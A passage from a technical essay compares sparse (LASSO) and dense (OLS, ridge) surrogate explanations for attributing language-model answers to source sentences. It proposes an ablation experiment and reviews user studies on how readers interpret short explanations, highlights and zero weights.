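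Another version of LIME in the study used the log-probability of the original statement, as ContextCite does. Its entailment gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.149, compared with 0.123 for leave-one-out using the same measure. Leave-one-out has no penalty, so this comes close to comparing a sparse method with a dense one. But LIME used 1,000 runs and leave-one-out about 16, and the two used different masks.

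With 1,000 ablations and 15 sentences, LASSO probably wouldn't estimate the weights much better than OLS. If all masks counted equally, OLS could estimate every weight to within about 0.06σ. LIME's distance weighting would make the error somewhat larger, but there would still be far more ablations than sentences.

The zeros could still affect which sentences the test keeps. OLS would give about half of the irrelevant sentences a small positive weight, so the test would keep them, while LASSO would drop many of them. Rezaee and colleagues didn't include an OLS or ridge version of LIME, which would have shown whether this makes a difference.

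Their comparison of total runs also depends on how many LIME uses per prompt. They calculate that the trained network needs fewer runs in total than LIME after 20 prompts, but this would take 625 prompts if LIME used 32 runs per prompt, as ContextCite can. The text-only version of LIME may need more than 32, though, because it has the model write a new response each time, and random differences between responses add noise.

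The researchers also measured agreement between methods, and this measure favors sparse references. An explanation agrees with a reference explanation if the sentence it ranks first has at least the second-highest distinct score in the reference. For a prompt with two sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores of 1.00 and 0.00 when asked which had influenced the response. The second-highest score is zero, so an explanation would agree with Gemini's whichever sentence it ranked first.

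### How to test the zeros alone

To find out whether zero weights make explanations more faithful, we need to compare sparse and dense surrogates fitted to the same ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made this comparison only for LASSO and OLS, and they measured only prediction error. In the benchmarks of ContextCite, AT2 and the 2026 study, the sparse and dense methods differ in their masks, number of runs or how they compute scores, so the results can't isolate the effect of the zero weights.

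A suitable experiment could use 400 answers to questions about long documents, with 256 random ablations for each answer. We would fit four surrogates to the same logits:

- ridge regression
- ridge regression, keeping only as many of the largest weights as LASSO does
- LASSO
- LASSO with a refit

Comparing the first two would show the effect of setting weights to zero. Comparing LASSO with its refit would show the effect of shrinkage. Comparing the refit with the shortened ridge list would help show whether LASSO chooses better sentences than ridge. Shapley estimates would need their own masks, but we could give them the same number of runs.

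Another 64 random ablations per answer would be enough to compute the LDS. With the first 256, that makes 128,000 runs, twice as many as AT2's training used. We could also refit the surrogates to subsets of 32, 64 and 128 ablations without running the model again.

The LDS would not show whether individual zero weights are correct, so we would also need to take existing masks and switch some zero-weight sentences from included to removed, or the reverse. We would also need to delete all the zero-weight sentences at once.

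We can estimate the LDS for a 98-sentence document with σ = 1. The table gives approximate correlations between predicted and actual logits on fresh masks. We assume that ridge uses the best possible penalty and that LASSO selects the two sentences with weights of 2 and 1.25 before the refit.

| Effects of the other 96 sentences | Ablations | Ridge | LASSO with refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
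| None | 256 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 or −0.2 each | 32 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 or −0.2 each | 256 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

With 32 ablations, the sparse surrogate predicts better even when all 96 of its zero weights are wrong. Thirty-two ablations are too few to estimate 98 weights well, and leaving out a small effect causes less error than estimating it badly. Even if LASSO found only the stronger of the two sentences, its correlations at 32 ablations would fall to about 0.63 and 0.53, still higher than ridge's. With 256 ablations, ridge predicts better when the small effects are real. A high LDS from a few ablations can therefore justify using LASSO to predict the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the sentences with zero weight have no effect.

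## Do shorter explanations help the people who read them?

A list of two sentences is quicker to read than a list of 98 scores, which is the usual argument for sparse explanations. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. OLS gives every sentence a weight, so a reader shown the weights in document order would have to look through all 98 to find the two that matter. Sorting the list would put those two at the top, but the reader still wouldn't know where to stop.

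Much of the best evidence on brevity comes from studies of simple models that people can read directly. Fewer studies cover post-hoc explanations, such as LASSO surrogates, which describe a complicated model from the outside.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, the two versions made the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from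 how the researchers presented the model.

Of the 1,250 participants in that experiment, those who saw two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

Seeing the coefficients also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and participants who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than those who didn't. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments. In the last one, it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, which suggests that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Showing two features instead of eight had no strong effect on whether people caught the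 mistake. In an unplanned analysis, though, people who saw eight coefficients were the worst at predicting both the model's output and the actual prices.

These results concern a simple model, and the benefit for prediction may not carry over to a surrogate. The two-feature model ignored the other six features, but a language model whose surrogate has two non-zero weights may still respond to the other 96 sentences.

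Lage and colleagues varied the length of explanations more directly. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of the 900 people they recruited, 367 met the criteria for the analysis. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines, and each extra line added about one second to people's answer times. In separate experiments, each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither extra lines nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

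Participants had to search those rules for the ones that applied. Someone with a sorted list of sentences can start at the top, so extra entries at the bottom should slow the reader down less.

### Short explanations of complicated models

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions* (2020), participants used post-hoc explanations, including SHAP, to judge which model was more accurate. The study found no evidence that the number of features affected their success (estimated effect 0.02, interval −0.03 to 0.06). However, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites a user study in which people found SHAP's displays harder to understand and more mentally demanding.

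Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished two ways to simplify an explanation, making it less sound or making it less complete. They called an explanation sound if everything in it was true of the system, and complete if it covered the whole system. Seventeen people listened to recommended songs and read paper explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. The recommender chose songs with 100 decision trees, and the soundest explanations showed some of these trees. Less sound explanations showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, or an even simpler tree with only one feature. These imitations are surrogates, so this part of the study is close to LIME.

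The group with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender. A group with moderately simplified explanations mostly got low scores, though the researchers had expected it to do best. People who saw one-feature trees gave the three lowest trust ratings. Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are weak evidence. The more complete explanations also described more of the recommendation process, such as how the system chose artists, so the study doesn't show that a longer list of weights would help.

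### Highlights and citations in AI answers

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) compared answers with zero, one and five citations. People trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. So a short list of citations may produce as much trust as a longer one.

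Readers also need to notice when an answer is wrong. In *HoT* (2025), language models highlighted the facts from the input that their reasoning used. People spent an average of 47 seconds checking these answers, nearly 25% less than without highlights. They recognized 84% of the correct answers as correct, but only 55% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is little better than guessing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding references to an answer tended to make people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. The references also made people take longer, so the benefit may depend on people reading them.

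A short list can also leave out the evidence against an answer. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to decide whether to include sentences from AI answers, given the source documents. For 20 of the 35 sentences, the documents contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, and the correct decision was to leave the sentence out. People made that decision 27.9% of the time without highlights, 23.4% with only the supporting evidence highlighted, and 51.9% with both kinds highlighted in different colours. Human annotators chose the highlighted evidence, so errors by a highlighting program can't explain the result.

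Chu and colleagues suggest that highlighting only supporting evidence makes people think they have seen everything relevant. The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be due to chance (p = 0.135), but the advantage of highlighting both kinds of evidence over supporting evidence alone is much clearer (p = 0.0003).

The signs of LASSO weights can't replace those two colours, because a sentence can have a large positive weight and still contradict the answer. The McMurdo sentence does this in the Antarctica example. A reader who assumes the listed sentences support the answer could miss the error, so an interface should label them as influences rather than evidence.

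### A fixed list or a ranked one

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of limiting what people read. Five students with a computer science background checked 100 claims. In one condition, they judged each claim using only a fixed set of sentences chosen by a language model. In the other, GPT-4o ranked all the candidate sentences, and the students read down the list until they had seen enough to decide.

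| Result | Fixed set | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74% | 94% |
| Wrong decisions | 3% | 1% |
| Undecided | 23% | 5% |
| Average number of sentences read | 3.85 | 2.48 |
| Claims where students read more than necessary | 35% | 10% |

The claims needed an average of 1.88 sentences. The fixed sets were longer on average but often lacked something the students needed. The same could happen with a LASSO explanation or with the three highest-scoring sentences from a dense one, since the reader doesn't choose where either stops. However, the two conditions used different methods to choose sentences, so the ranked list may have done better partly because its sentences were better. Five students are also too few to tell how other readers would do.

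*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that readers can expand, first to an excerpt and then to the sources that the excerpt cites. With these citations, participants wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims than with a system for chatting about papers, for comparable effort. An explanation can therefore start short and still let readers get more detail.

### What readers make of a zero

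An unhighlighted sentence looks the same whether the method didn't select it, its effect was too small to detect, or it had no effect. Studies of related displays suggest that many readers would assume it had no effect.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), some participants saw images altered to change a classifier's output. Twenty-nine said the background hadn't changed and concluded it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a slight change, and 12 of them decided the background was relevant, although it counted as irrelevant in the study. Their mistake is a reason to give irrelevant sentences zero weight, because if a dense explanation gives every sentence a faint highlight, some readers may think they all matter.

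Thirty-eight participants in the same study expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. A sparse explanation can fail to meet that expectation when two sentences state the same fact and only one passes the threshold. The reader may conclude that the model used one sentence and ignored the other.

In the recommender study, the one-feature trees listed the other six song features as "Not used for this prediction", which is very close to displaying a zero weight. That was true of the simplified tree, but the recommender's 100 trees could use those features. One participant said they couldn't understand why the system kept returning to loudness and didn't use energy. They had assumed that the recommender didn't use energy because the simplified tree didn't.

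*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a similar problem with explanations more generally. People understood what an explanation stated but had trouble recognising what it left unspecified. The explanations they understood best were also more likely to mislead them in this way.

Readers can misjudge highlighted text too. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found that a word's length affected how important people thought it was, even when the display showed its importance directly. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the importance of nearby words also affected these judgments. Both studies used single words, so it is unclear whether highlighting a sentence would change how readers judge the sentences around it.

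### Showing what the method could have missed

An interface could label each sentence as having a detected effect, no detectable effect or an unresolved effect. It could also show how often repeated fits selected each sentence, or give an interval for its effect. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) describes ways to compute such intervals, including running the explainer several times and measuring how much each score varies. In one of its examples, only three of 100 features had significant scores. Showing all 100 intervals would make the explanation long again, so an interface could show intervals for the top sentences and keep the rest one click away.

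One label could cover all the unlisted sentences. In the earlier example with 128 fresh ablations, it could read, "Removing a sentence whose estimate is close to zero probably changes the odds of the answer by a factor of less than 1.8." The label could also include the result of deleting all the unlisted sentences at once.

Such labels might help, but they could also add so much detail that people stop reading. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) has a suitable design for testing the labels. It compared explanations that showed uncertainty with ones that suppressed it, and measured trust, perceived helpfulness and decision quality. For zero weights, we would also ask readers whether deleting a particular unlisted sentence would change the answer, then delete it to check.

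### LASSO or the top of a dense list?

If an interface shows two sentences, the reader has the same amount to read whether LASSO selected them or the software took the top two from a dense list. In the six-sentence document, both approaches give A and B. If α is too small, LASSO can give most of the irrelevant sentences non-zero weights, and the interface still has to cut the list.

LASSO therefore improves on a shortened OLS list only if it chooses better sentences or a better place to end the list. In the earlier 98-sentence example with 256 ablations, the largest OLS weight among the 96 irrelevant sentences would be around 0.4, well below the relevant weights of 2 and 1.25, so cutting the OLS list to two would almost always give the right pair. With only 32 ablations, LASSO is more likely than OLS to find the right sentences. LASSO also did better than OLS in Karakaya and Ercetin's comparison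 of equally long lists.

With a well-chosen α, the list also grows or shrinks with the number of detectable effects, unlike a fixed top three. But a dense fit can also produce such a list if the software shows only weights larger than about three sampling errors, which is 0.48 in the example with 256 ablations.

Neither approach removes repetition. If two copies of a fact both appear at the top, the second takes up space that could have gone to a different fact, so grouping copies before the fit would help more than changing the regression.

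A dense list has one advantage for readers who want to see more than the top sentences, because it also ranks those that a single LASSO fit leaves tied at zero. But software can rank these by the order in which they enter the LASSO path, without rerunning the language model. With 32 ablations, this would rank about 31 of the 98 sentences, and the order of the later ones would be mostly due to chance. The interface could let readers continue down that list, with a line marking where the effects become too small to distinguish from noise.
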